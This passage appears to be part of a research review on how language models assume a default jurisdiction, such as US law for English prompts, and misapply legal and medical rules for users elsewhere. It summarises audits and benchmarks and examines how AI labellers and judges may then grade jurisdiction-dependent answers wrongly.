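The language of the prompt had more effect on which country's rules the models described than where the developer was based. When instructed to give one answer, Chinese models described American rules in 81% of their replies to English prompts and China's rules in fewer than 1%. Under the same instruction, American models described China's rules in 59% of their replies to Chinese prompts and American rules in none. All seven models showed the same pattern under all three conditions, though to different degrees. Across the three conditions, GPT-5.4 described American rules in 25% of its replies to English prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 54%.

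The one-answer condition is the closest to what an AI labeller faces when it must choose between two answers. The resemblance is only suggestive, because Wang and Suresh tested how models answer, not how they grade.

The prompts are also unlike most real questions. "Minimum wage setting mechanisms" reads like an encyclopaedia heading, and a general reply to it is adequate. People with a real problem ask about their own case and often reveal where they are, for instance by mentioning a W-2 form or the NHS. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark of information-seeking questions, accepts both as signs of the jurisdiction. Wang and Suresh present their prompts as a diagnostic test, not as a sample of what people ask.

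The Chinese wording may have led models to assume mainland China. The prompts use simplified characters, which are standard there but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. One prompt also names "administrative reconsideration", a procedure that has its own statute in mainland China. The researchers acknowledge that the translated wording could explain part of the difference between the languages.

Both audits also used only one wording per question in each language. Vo and colleagues found that only about a quarter of strong preferences held when they put the same choice in a different everyday setting. Their prompts were about arbitrary choices, where a change of setting can reasonably change the answer. Still, a model may assume a different jurisdiction for "My boss just sacked me, can he do that?" than for "Employment contract rules and termination protections".

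### Does the default follow the language?

These results could mean that models infer the jurisdiction from the language of the question, or that they assume the United States whatever the language. Chinese prompts are a better test than English ones, because both explanations are consistent with American answers to English prompts. The Chinese results in Wang and Suresh's audit clearly favour the first explanation, since American rules appeared in between 0% and 5.6% of replies, depending on the system prompt and on where the developer was based.

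LocQA seems to support the other explanation, since American answers exceeded the expected overlap by 24 percentage points across 11 languages, but much of the conflict comes from how the two audits count. The Korean reply that listed three dialling codes raises LocQA's measure of US bias, whereas Wang and Suresh would have marked it as covering several countries. LocQA's closest category to their "United States" label is erasure, which made up 6.5% of replies, not far above their range. The audits used different questions and mostly different models, so the similarity may be partly luck. In both audits, though, models seldom gave only the American answer when a question was not in English.

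The type of question probably explains some of the remaining difference. LocQA asks for single facts, and a few of its questions have famous American answers, such as "When was the declaration of independence signed?" A model can also add an American number to a Korean one in a few words. Describing a second country's pension system takes a paragraph, so a model that has started on China's may be less likely to add the American one. LocQA's legal questions show low US bias, which is consistent with this explanation, but three questions are too few to support it.

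Chinese could also be a special case, because most people who write in it live in one country, which makes the language a much stronger clue to the jurisdiction than Spanish is. Separating these effects would require putting both sets of questions to the same models in the same languages and coding the replies in the same way. It would be best to test the newest models, since developers have already replaced many of those in the two audits.

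The results so far fit a combination of the two explanations. The language of the question narrows the choice to the countries that use it, models tend to choose the largest or most prominent of those, and they often mention the American answer as well. Our tenant in Leeds lives under English law, but if she asks about her deposit, a model that commits to one country is likely to give her an American rule in response to English and a Chinese rule in response to Chinese.

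### Where the defaults could come from

Wang and Suresh suggest that the defaults could come from the models' training text, the feedback used in tuning, or location settings that providers do not disclose. They say their audit cannot establish the cause.

Training text may explain which jurisdiction a model assumes, because a model learns which words tend to occur together. If most English pages that mention "income tax" also mention the Internal Revenue Service, a model will tend to answer an English question about income tax by referring to American institutions. Chinese pages about income tax presumably mention China's tax authority more often.

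American sources supply much of the training text. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) cites an estimate that 51.3% of C4, a widely used collection of web pages, came from pages hosted in the United States. India was next, at 3.4%. Hosting is only a rough guide to where a page's content comes from, because a British law firm can keep its website on an American server.

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings and words. The American forms were more common in all six collections of training text they examined, and in C4 they made up 75% of the spellings. These figures do not show how much of the text concerns each country's rules, since a lawyer in Manila may write about Philippine tenancies in American English. Training models on different mixtures of text would directly test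 whether the mixture changes their default jurisdictions. Without such a test, the explanation that training text determines the default is plausible but untested.

Feedback could strengthen a default that the text created, or create a new one. If the people who write and rank replies are mostly American, they may prefer replies that fit American life, and a labeller model with an American default could favour them too. Nayeem and Rafiei found American forms in 80% of the matches in public preference data, compared with 76% in the main group of datasets of example replies. The difference is small and again concerns spelling and vocabulary.

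Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, offer stronger evidence that tuning can change how a model treats countries. They described disputes between two countries to seven pairs of base and tuned models and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. In six of the seven pairs, tuning moved the model towards its developer's country or region. The largest change was in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which had no clear leaning before tuning and favoured China by about 18 to 1 afterwards. The six-out-of-seven result is only suggestive, because chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

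Taking a country's side in a dispute is also different from assuming its tax code. In Wang and Suresh's audit, Chinese models described American rules when prompted in English, whereas a bias towards the developer's country would have led them to describe Chinese rules. So it remains untested whether feedback affects the default jurisdiction, and the studies of OLMo give no reason to assume that preference labels are the training step that determines it.

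Hidden location settings are easier to assess. When ChatGPT searches the web, it may estimate a user's country, state or city from their internet address, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* describes a similar use of approximate location for features such as web search. DuckDuckGo can add the user's city to the instructions its chat service, Duck.ai, sends to a model, but this setting is off by default.

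Settings like these cannot fully explain Wang and Suresh's results. The researchers ran three of the seven models on their own machines, where no provider could add a location, and those models showed the same difference between English and Chinese. A location setting would also normally indicate the same country in both languages. Hidden instructions could still have made the difference larger or smaller for the four models they reached through a provider's service.

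Location settings could have more influence in consumer apps. If the app places our tenant in Leeds, the assistant might search for the English deposit rule without asking where she lives, so neither audit necessarily describes what she would see. The same setting could lead the assistant to the wrong rule for the American who moved from Los Angeles to Leeds and wants her old deposit back, because her IP address would point to England.

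## Errors that remain when the jurisdiction is named

If our tenant adds "I rent in Leeds" to her question, the question is no longer underspecified, but the model can still make at least three kinds of error. It may never have learned England's ten-day rule (an unknown rule). It may have learned the rule but answer with a better-known one from elsewhere, such as California's 21-day rule (a displaced rule). Or it may cite a real statute or court case that has no force in England (a foreign citation).

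To choose a fix, a developer needs to know which failure has occurred. Supplying the text of the English rule should help a model that never learned it, but a model that uses a better-known rule instead may still apply that rule even when given the right text. Most studies count wrong answers without separating the causes, so readers often have to infer them.

### Thirty conflicts between guidelines

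Neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine, is a good test because professional societies in different countries sometimes recommend different scans for the same patient. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 fictional cases, each based on a different conflict between a US guideline and one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. The conflicts were over whether to scan at all, the type of scan, its timing or its technical protocol. The researchers gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

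When the prompt contained only the case, each model followed the US guideline in 27 of the 30 cases. When the cases were translated into French, the models still followed it in 24 to 26. These replies were not strictly errors, because the prompts named no country. The French version is a weak test of whether models infer the country from the language, because the alternative to the US guideline was sometimes British.

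The researchers then ran each case twice, telling the models to use the American guideline in one run and the rival guideline in the other.

Acute stroke is one example from the study. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital in Lille an hour after losing the use of her right arm. American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French protocols favour an early MRI, which gives doctors more information about the cause and the likely outcome. Her doctor describes the case to a model and asks "Which imaging should I perform?" without saying where she works. If the model replies "CT", it has followed American practice. If the doctor asks again and names the French guideline, only "MRI" is correct, and a model that repeats "CT" has made the error that the study measured.

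That error would be hard to spot because CT is a reasonable choice for a stroke. The harm would come from choosing CT at a hospital where the staff may have organised treatment around an early MRI.

The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30. The last two columns show the remedies the researchers tried, letting the model search the web and attaching the guideline as a PDF.

| Model | Origin of the named guideline | Name only | With web search | With guideline text |
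|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | United States | 23 | 27 | 30 |
| o3 | Elsewhere | 11 | 24 | 27 |
| Mistral Large | United States | 24 | 25 | 28 |
| Mistral Large | Elsewhere | 9 | 19 | 24 |
| DeepSeek R1 | United States | 26 | 24 | 28 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Elsewhere | 9 | 15 | 26 |

When given only the name, the models were right for 77% to 87% of the American guidelines and 30% to 37% of the others. Across all 60 prompts, they scored 55% to 58%. A model that always followed the American guideline, regardless of the instruction, would have scored 50%.

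These figures don't estimate how often a model picks the wrong scan in ordinary practice, because the researchers chose only cases where guidelines conflict. Naming a guideline also demands more of the model than naming a country, since the model has to recall what a particular document recommends. Even the American scores were slightly lower when the prompt named the guideline than when it named nothing. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the models had learned usual American practice better than the content of the guidelines.

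### What search and the full text repaired

Web search helped o3 most and DeepSeek least. Attaching the text worked better for all three models. With the text attached, Mistral's accuracy was 87% and DeepSeek's was exactly 90%, although the paper's abstract reports accuracies above 90% for every model. The researchers sent the original prompts through the companies' APIs but tested the remedies on the companies' public websites, so other differences between the two versions may have affected the scores.

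The attached text cut the three models' combined errors on non-American guidelines from 61 to 13. Many of the original errors therefore probably occurred because the models hadn't learned the rule. In other cases, a model may have partly learned the rule but applied a different one, since supplying the text could correct that kind of error too. Missing text can't explain the 13 errors that remained. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the models' software misread the files or that the models failed to find the relevant passage in a long document.

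The researchers also tried MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026. It answered 15 of the 30 prompts correctly for American guidelines and one of 30 for the others. It has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the other models, so its results are weak evidence of whether medical training helps.

### Newer medical models

The three main models date from spring 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) tested seven more recent models, all from Google's Gemini family. They used *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for doctors with US and International editions. A language model compared the two editions on 82 topics and turned the differences into 731 patient cases, each with one set of grading criteria per edition. The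 prompt named the region.

All seven models' plans met the American criteria more often than the International ones, by 11.1 percentage points on average. Web search raised the International score by 4.2 points and barely changed the American one. Providing the article from the right edition raised the International score by 18.9 points, to 77.0%, which implies a score of about 58% without help.

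Comparing these remedies by the size of the gap alone would be misleading. With search, the models still met the International criteria only about 62% of the time, even though search reduced the gap to about 6.5 points, close to the 5.4 points with the article.

Every model scored lower with the article from the wrong edition than with no article. A British doctor whose search returns a clear American page could therefore get a worse answer than if she had not searched.

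Bergamaschi and colleagues also describe replies that use local terms but apply American criteria. A model might mention NHS pathways, a 999 transfer or Hartmann's solution (an intravenous fluid), then use a threshold for diagnosis or treatment that is more typical of the United States. They don't report how often this happened. These replies are worrying because a reader who sees "999" and "NHS" will reasonably assume the rest of the answer is British too.

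The test has some weaknesses. Google built it and graded the answers with its own Gemini model. The researchers compared the grader with doctors on 200 cases and found exact agreement on 89%, but they drew all 200 from the US edition. The "International" edition combines guidance from Britain, Europe, Australasia and the United States, so an answer that satisfies it may not match the official advice in any one country.

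The Gemini results show that the problem persists in newer models, but not whether it is shrinking. The cases and scoring are too different to compare the 11-point gap with the gap of about 49 points in the neuroradiology study.

### Antibiotics and bowel-cancer screening

An earlier study, *GP or ChatGPT* (Nguyen, Amin and colleagues, 2025), separates the parts of a medical answer that vary by country from those that mostly don't. It gave six models 24 short case descriptions from the medical literature, all of patients with possible infections, and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a small version of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. The study compared their answers with national guidelines for the United States, the UK, Ireland and Norway, which differ partly because bacteria resist different drugs in different places.

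The table shows averages of the six models' published scores. The prompts for the UK, Ireland and Norway named the country, but the American scores seem to come from prompts that didn't.

| Part of the answer | United States | UK | Ireland | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 97% | 97% | 96% | 96% |
| Whether to prescribe an antibiotic | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Which antibiotic | 85% | 71% | 83% | 56% |
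| Dose and duration | 40% | 31% | 18% | 6% |
| Correct national guideline cited | 73% | 60% | 20% | 8% |

The models diagnosed a Norwegian patient as accurately as an American one, but did worse for the Norwegian patient on details that a national guideline sets, especially the dose. A test that checked only the diagnosis would not have detected this difference.

Norway's low scores may be partly because its guideline is in Norwegian and the prompts were in English. Language can't be the whole explanation, though, because the models seldom cited Ireland's English-language guideline correctly either. The models nearly always cited something; for Norway, they gave a reference in at least 96% of replies, but no model gave the right one in more than 13%.

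Four general practitioners (GPs), one from each country, answered the same cases and always cited the right guideline. They chose the recommended antibiotic in 58% to 92% of cases and the right dose and duration in 50% to 75%. Claude scored 92% on British doses, higher than any of the GPs, so naming the country can work well when a model knows the local guideline. One GP per country is too few to say how doctors compare with models in general. The drug and dose scores also appear to be based on only the 12 cases that called for an antibiotic, so one case changes a model's score by about 8 points.

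*Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4.5's advice on screening for bowel cancer. In April 2025 four of the researchers, in Canada, Italy, Romania and the UK, gave it the same 54 cases. Its advice was fully correct in 27 cases for Canada, 34 for Italy, 22 for Romania and 30 for the UK. For a 65-year-old who had had a polyp removed, ChatGPT recommended a check every year, but the guidelines called for one after three years.

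This study is weaker evidence about the effect of naming the country, because the article doesn't make clear whether the prompts named it or left ChatGPT to work it out from the connection. Romania and Italy also lack complete national guidelines, so the researchers relied on local surgeons to judge many answers. Romania had the fewest fully correct answers, but the surgeons marked none of its answers as wrong, compared with seven of the UK answers, so it is hard to say where ChatGPT did worst. Asking in Romanian or Italian instead of English made almost no difference.

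### Legal answers for three cities

In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for law. They took 100 problems about housing, work, family, crime and traffic from a Reddit forum and removed obvious clues to location. They then told GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The models had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two of the researchers, both lawyers, checked the 900 summaries against the actual laws.

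They called a summary a hallucination if it didn't match the provision the model cited. The hallucination was minor if the summary was right in most essential respects, and major otherwise. Each figure below is a share of all answers for that city.

| City | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The rates include some errors that don't make the advice wrong. One of the problems was our tenant's, in which a landlord had kept a deposit for 45 days. For Los Angeles, a model correctly gave the limit as 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the relevant California Civil Code section instead of (h)(1). The lawyers marked this as a minor hallucination, although it would not have harmed a tenant who relied on the answer.

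Replies stating that no written law applied also count as free of hallucination in these rates. Gemini gave that reply about a quarter of the time, which makes its hallucination rate look lower. Excluding those replies raises the overall rates to roughly 50%, 61% and 68%, in the same order.

All 32 answers about Sydney that cited the New South Wales Residential Tenancies Act, which governs rental deposits there, contained an error. Answers that cited Australia's national Fair Work Act had a hallucination rate of 39%. Curran and colleagues suggest that models do worse on state law because less has been written about it online.

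Population can't fully explain the results, because English law covers more people than Californian law and the models still did worse on London. How each place organises its laws may also matter. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most everyday problems, and 78 for London. The forum's users are also largely American, so their problems may suit American law better even with the place names removed.

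The models invented a whole law in only 0.5% of answers. More often, they cited a real law but got the section or its content wrong. This looks more like incomplete knowledge of local law than use of another country's law in its place.

### Foreign law in Australian answers

Displacement is easier to see in *The Allens AI Australian law benchmark*, whose first results the Australian law firm Allens published in 2024. Allens lawyers told five chatbots to answer questions about Australian law from an Australian perspective, but many of the answers relied on British or European Union law. In answering a question about intellectual property in a price index, GPT-4 referred to database rights that exist in the EU but not in Australia. Linklaters' *Australia* (2024), a summary by a firm allied with Allens, described such answers as "infected" by the law of larger jurisdictions.

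The foreign law that displaced Australian law came more from Britain and the EU than from the United States. Allens suggests that the models may have learned that Australian lawyers treat British sources as more relevant than American ones. If so, models may replace a local rule with one from a similar legal system, even when another country's rule is better known. That similarity makes the error harder for a non-lawyer to notice.

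The chatbots also presented foreign cases as Australian ones. The English courts decided a case between the software company Navitaire and the airline easyJet. A chatbot cited a nonexistent case, "Navitaire Inc v Jetstar Airways", which replaced easyJet with an Australian airline and carried an Australian court reference. This error is related to citing a foreign case, but a search would at least expose it.

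Those models are now old, and the firm repeated the test in April 2025 with seven set-ups, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. The average mark for legal substance rose from 1.92 to 4.3 out of 5, and the share of answers with missing or invented legal sources fell from 32% to 23%. Allens (2025) still listed "cross-jurisdiction infection" among the remaining problems.

Nearly all the answers to one patent question in the repeat test used the "doctrine of equivalents", which can extend a patent to things that its wording doesn't strictly cover. This doctrine is part of American law but not Australian law. In one reply, GPT-4o correctly said that Australian law had no such doctrine, but applied it anyway, claiming without a source that a Canadian case had influenced Australian courts. A lack of knowledge can't explain that reply, because it included the correct rule.

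When asked a contract question set in Parramatta, New South Wales, Gemini 2.0 relied mostly on a Canadian online guide, the Clicklaw Wikibook, and its only primary source was an English case from 1962. Allens notes that access to web search did not necessarily improve the quality of citations.

### A newer legal test

*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on the law of China, California and Germany. Its questions start from facts that could arise in any of the three, such as a 16-year-old buying an online membership. In California the teenager may be able to cancel the contract, while in China and Germany the contract's validity may depend on a guardian's approval.

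When a multiple-choice question named one jurisdiction, GPT-5.6 chose the right answer 99.6% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 98.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 100%. These scores probably overstate how reliable the models are once the jurisdiction is named. The researchers kept a question only if three other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agreed on its answer and cited suitable law for it, which probably removed many of the questions that models get wrong. Choosing from a list is also easier than writing an answer.

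The models did worse when they had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its conclusion. Claude got all three right on 86.9% of questions, GPT-5.6 on 43.7% and Gemini on 40.5%. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can recognise the right legal outcomes and still assign them to the wrong legal systems.

Claude's result supports that conclusion, but the other two models' results look odd. A model that confuses German law with Chinese law should still get California right. GPT-5.6 was right about each single jurisdiction only 47% to 51% of the time, barely more often than it was right about all three, so when it failed, it usually got all three wrong. Trouble with the answer format could produce that pattern as easily as trouble with the law. The researchers also kept only questions that close predecessors of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had passed, which makes these results stranger.

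The three models cited sources poorly even in the easy task, where they chose almost every answer correctly. The researchers scored citations from 0 to 100 by how well they matched the correct legal sources, and the models' averages ranged from 46 to 61. Retrieving legal texts for the models only slightly improved the combined score for answers and citations.

### Telling the three failures apart

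A tester could separate an unknown rule from a displaced one by asking the model for the rule alone ("What are England's rules on returning a tenant's deposit?") and, in a separate conversation, asking the tenant's full question. If both answers are wrong, the model probably hasn't learned the rule. If it can state the rule but doesn't apply it to the tenant, something has displaced it. None of the studies here did this systematically, so we don't yet know how common displaced rules are compared with unknown ones.

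Repeating a question may give another clue to the cause of an error. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found more hallucinations where the wording of the replies varied more. Varied replies suggest that the model is guessing, as one would expect if it doesn't know the rule. If another rule has displaced the correct one, the model might instead give the same wrong answer every time, and a developer who trusts consistent answers would miss the error. Curran and colleagues' data don't test this prediction.

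Asking a model for its source is a poor check on what it knows. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), no model, including GPT-5, correctly identified the title of the relevant medical guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or international body. GPT-5 generally did better than the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, except on guidelines from mainland China. So the developer's location, which seems to have little effect on a model's default jurisdiction, may have more effect on the model's knowledge of local documents.

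Citations need a separate check that the cited law applies in the named jurisdiction. Software that looks up each cited law will catch an invented case, such as the one against Jetstar, but it will accept section 1950.5 of the California Civil Code in an answer to our tenant in Leeds, because that law exists and does set a 21-day deadline.

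## How an AI labeller gives the wrong label

An AI labeller is itself a language model, so it probably assumes the same default jurisdictions and has the same gaps in local knowledge as the models it grades. Developers mainly use four labelling methods: comparing two answers, scoring an answer against a rubric, checking it against a reference answer, and checking its claims by web search. An assumed jurisdiction can affect the label in all four, but at different points.

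### Comparing two answers

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) includes a typical comparison prompt. It instructs the labeller to act as an impartial judge, consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and ignore the order and length of the answers. The question and the two answers follow, and the labeller replies "A", "B" or "C", where "C" means a tie. Neither this prompt nor the paper's separate prompt for factual accuracy has a field for the user's location, although a labeller often can't judge the accuracy of a legal answer without knowing which jurisdiction it should apply to.

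Suppose a labeller assumes a US setting and judges by California's deposit rule. It compares three candidate replies to our tenant's deposit question, two at a time. One reply gives California's 21 days, and another gives England's ten. The third says the rule depends on where she rents and asks for the country or state.

| Pair | Label if the labeller assumes the United States | Right label for the tenant in Leeds |
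|---|---|---|
| California rule or English rule | California rule | English rule |
| California rule or clarifying question | California rule | Clarifying question |
| English rule or clarifying question | Clarifying question | English rule |

In the top pair, the labeller marks a correct local answer wrong and a wrong-jurisdiction answer right. In the middle pair, it marks down a clarifying question, probably because the assistant seems to be avoiding a question it could have answered. In the bottom pair, it rates the clarifying question higher, but only because it treats the English rule as false.

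Together, the labels rank the California rule first, the clarifying question second and the English rule last. The correct order for the tenant in Leeds is the reverse. All three labels would be correct for a tenant in Los Angeles.

The bottom pair is harder to label than the table suggests. The English rule is the best answer for the tenant in Leeds, but an assistant that didn't know where she lived could only have guessed that it applied. Rewarding that guess would encourage the assistant to give the same answer to someone in Los Angeles, so the best answer for one user is not always the best one to train on.

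A scope statement can also lower an answer's grade. If the English reply began "If you rent in England", readers elsewhere would know not to rely on it. But a labeller that assumes the user is American may treat the whole reply as irrelevant, since the user never mentioned England.

No published study appears to have tested AI labellers on pairs of answers that differ only in jurisdiction, so the link in this example between a default jurisdiction and a wrong label is inferred from how models answer questions. The inference is reasonable, since Wang and Suresh found that models told to give a single answer described American rules in about three-quarters of their replies to English-language prompts. But a labeller that would itself have given the California rule might read an answer giving the English rule and realise that the user could be in England.

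The nearest test is in *Poli-Bias* (2026), which tests for bias in models' responses to prompts about international conflicts. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.5 and GLM-4.7, compared responses to versions of a prompt that concerned different countries, and scored how unequally the model had treated those countries. The scores changed only slightly when the researchers hid the countries' names in a subset of the pairs. This is mildly reassuring about favouritism towards particular countries, but it is little guide to how AI labellers grade questions about deposits, because the judges were looking for unequal treatment and didn't need to know any country's rules.

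Developers often run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdict changes. This removes a preference for whichever answer comes first, but it would not catch the error either. A labeller that assumes the United States will choose the California rule in both orders, so its label will look dependable.

### When neither answer is right

For a tenant in Sydney, the Californian and English answers are both wrong, because a state agency holds her deposit. A labeller that can't tell which of two answers is more accurate may choose the clearer, more confident or more familiar one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that AI judges favour text they find predictable (text with low perplexity). If a labeller has read more about American tenancies than Australian ones, the predictable answer may often be the American one, though nobody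 seems to have tested this.

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when labellers receive the missing information. They collected 3,580 questions from five datasets for testing models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context. The researchers then had models write that context as follow-up questions with answers, such as whether someone asking about coffee has high blood pressure. The user's location was one of 18 kinds of context.

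With the context, agreement among AI labellers rose by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points, and agreement among human labellers rose by about 3 to 5. The share of judgements that rested on surface features such as style fell by 5 to 7 points, and in some cases the context reversed the ranking of two models. The study used 2024 models and pooled every kind of context, so it can't show how much location matters, but it shows that labels for underspecified questions depend partly on what the labeller has to assume.

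A labeller that doesn't know where the user lives could reasonably call a tie. But Wang and colleagues found that ties caused most of the contradictions in their comparisons, as when a labeller rates A equal to B, and B equal to C, but prefers A to C. They propose two ways to resolve ambiguous ties, one of which favours lower perplexity. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, their methods reduced the share of contradictory sets of answers from 15.2% to 4.4%. This is an improvement for most questions, but for the deposit question the perplexity method could turn a justified tie into a preference for the better-known rule.

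There is less evidence on how labellers grade clarifying questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question but answer as if it were fully specified. It attributed this partly to the rewards used in training. That would fit with labellers marking clarifying questions down, but the paper did not measure whether they do.

Labellers may also rarely see a reply that asks where the user lives. In *LUCid* (2026), models with no information about the user consistently gave American or Western answers to location-sensitive questions instead of asking. If neither reply in a pair asks, the labeller cannot favour asking.

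### Scoring against a rubric

When a labeller grades with a rubric, the person or model that wrote the criteria may already have assumed a jurisdiction. A labeller applying the criterion "States that the landlord has 21 days" will fail both an answer based on English law and a response that asks which jurisdiction applies, even if the labeller has no default jurisdiction. A vaguer criterion, such as "States the legal deadline correctly", leaves the labeller to choose the jurisdiction.

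A rubric can also tell a labeller to check whether a reply assumes a jurisdiction. *WildSEEK* includes one for what it calls "US bias". It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with and without web search, on 3,077 English questions that people had asked chatbots. A smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded the replies.

In the first of the rubric's three steps, the labeller looks in the question for explicit clues to the jurisdiction, such as a US state, Medicare, the NHS or Universal Credit (a British welfare benefit). If it finds none, the jurisdiction counts as unknown.

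The labeller then looks for signs that the reply has assumed US rules apply. These include naming an American regulator as the main authority, presenting "$250,000 insured" as a universal figure, and treating at-will employment as the general rule.

In the last step, the labeller fails a reply that presents such details as if they applied everywhere. A reply passes if it clearly says that the details are American or prompts the user to check local rules. It also passes if it correctly applies the rules of a country that the question indicated, or if its content does apply everywhere.

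The rubric tests for American framing, not whether the rule is right for the user. "Your landlord has 21 days" mentions no regulator, dollar amount or American legal term, so a labeller could easily pass it without recognising that this is California's deadline. A reply that assumes the user is in England without saying so would also pass. The scoring instructions also don't cover a reply that applies American rules to a question mentioning the NHS, because the failing grade is only for questions whose jurisdiction is unknown.

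The table shows the share of replies that failed. Factual questions have a single verifiable answer, while analytical ones call for advice, comparison or judgement.

| Model | Factual, no search | Factual, with search | Analytical, no search | Analytical, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.9% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 14.2% | 9.1% | 13.4% | 9.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6% | 21.0% | 9.5% | 20.6% |

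Across the three models, 9.13% of replies failed without search and 13.13% failed with it. Search lowered Gemini's failure rate, but raised GPT-5.4's and roughly doubled Claude's. *WildSEEK* reports no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude, but it tested only whether search reduced failures, so it could not have detected an increase.

### Why the overall rate is too low

These rates cover every question in the set, including many to which jurisdiction is irrelevant. There is little opportunity to assume American law when answering "Foods high in protein", for example. The total also includes questions that mention the United States, for which assuming American law can't be an error.

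Suppose that only jurisdiction-dependent questions can fail. If they make up a share *d* of all the questions, and *r* is the overall failure rate, then

*failure rate on jurisdiction-dependent questions* = *r* / *d*

*WildSEEK* doesn't report *d*, the share of its questions that depend on jurisdiction. If *d* were a half, the 9.13% failure rate without search would mean that 18% of replies to those questions failed. If it were a quarter, 37% would have failed. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, and are probably somewhat high for any given *d*, because replies to other questions can fail too. For instance, one of the paper's examples of US bias is a reply about easy ways to make money, which recommended American companies (DoorDash and Craigslist) rather than applying American rules.

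A reply that failed may still have given the user a correct answer. Many of the people who wrote the questions may well have been American, and a reply that assumed they were in the United States would have suited them.

### How well people and the AI judge agreed

To check the AI judge, two of the researchers graded a sample of replies themselves. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For US bias, kappa was 0.28 at first and 0.40 after they discussed their disagreements. Both values were the lowest of any criterion they reported. Across all the criteria, kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.79. One of the two then settled the remaining disagreements, so the grades used to check the judge on US bias partly reflect one person's judgement.

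The AI judge matched those grades on about 26 of 31 replies. Its precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.82. This would normally mean that people had also flagged 72% of the replies the judge flagged, and that the judge caught 82% of the replies people had flagged. But the F1 score given with them is 0.85, and an F1 score usually combines precision and recall and lies between them. The precision and recall may therefore be averages over biased and unbiased replies.

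*WildSEEK* also reports the judge's overall accuracy inconsistently, because its text gives figures for GPT-5.4-mini that one of its tables lists under another model, Qwen 3.6. The row for US bias is the same for both models, so this doesn't affect it. But the sample is only 31 replies, so a single reply changes the accuracy by about three percentage points.

This judge had detailed instructions to look for American assumptions, and examples of them. A labeller with an ordinary comparison prompt has neither, so it will probably notice fewer of these assumptions.

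Few researchers seem to check for this kind of problem. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 studies that used AI judges. Most of the judges scored one answer at a time against set criteria. Thirty-six of the studies did not test for bias, and none assessed whether the judge took the patient's context into account, which could include the country where they are being treated.

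The review also warns about using related models to write and grade answers. GPT models were the only judges in 27 of the studies. If a GPT model recommends an American dose to a French patient, a GPT judge may accept it because both learned the same figure. Li and colleagues point out that high agreement could then mean either accurate grading or shared ignorance. Only three of the studies used the judge's scores to train a model, so most of this evidence comes from evaluation.

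### Checking against a reference answer

An AI labeller can give the wrong label despite having a reference answer. If the reference gives California's 21-day deadline, a labeller that follows it will reject the English rule, which is the correct answer. Even when the reference gives the English rule, the labeller may ignore it, apply the 21-day deadline and mark the correct answer wrong.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether AI judges follow a reference that contradicts the answer they would otherwise give. They replaced correct reference answers with false ones and wrote candidate answers to match each version. The judge's task was to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, even when both were false.

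Many of the 13 judges did not consistently follow the reference answer they were given. GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 98.5% with the original references to 49.8% when the researchers substituted random answers of the same type. When they substituted plausible wrong answers, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. Accuracy fell especially far when the candidate answer matched the false reference, so judges were rejecting answers that they should have accepted by that reference.

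The judges' own beliefs seem to explain this. When the researchers chose a false reference that the judge already believed, the drop almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the instructions when the reference didn't conflict with their beliefs. Larger models were not consistently better, and more detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem.

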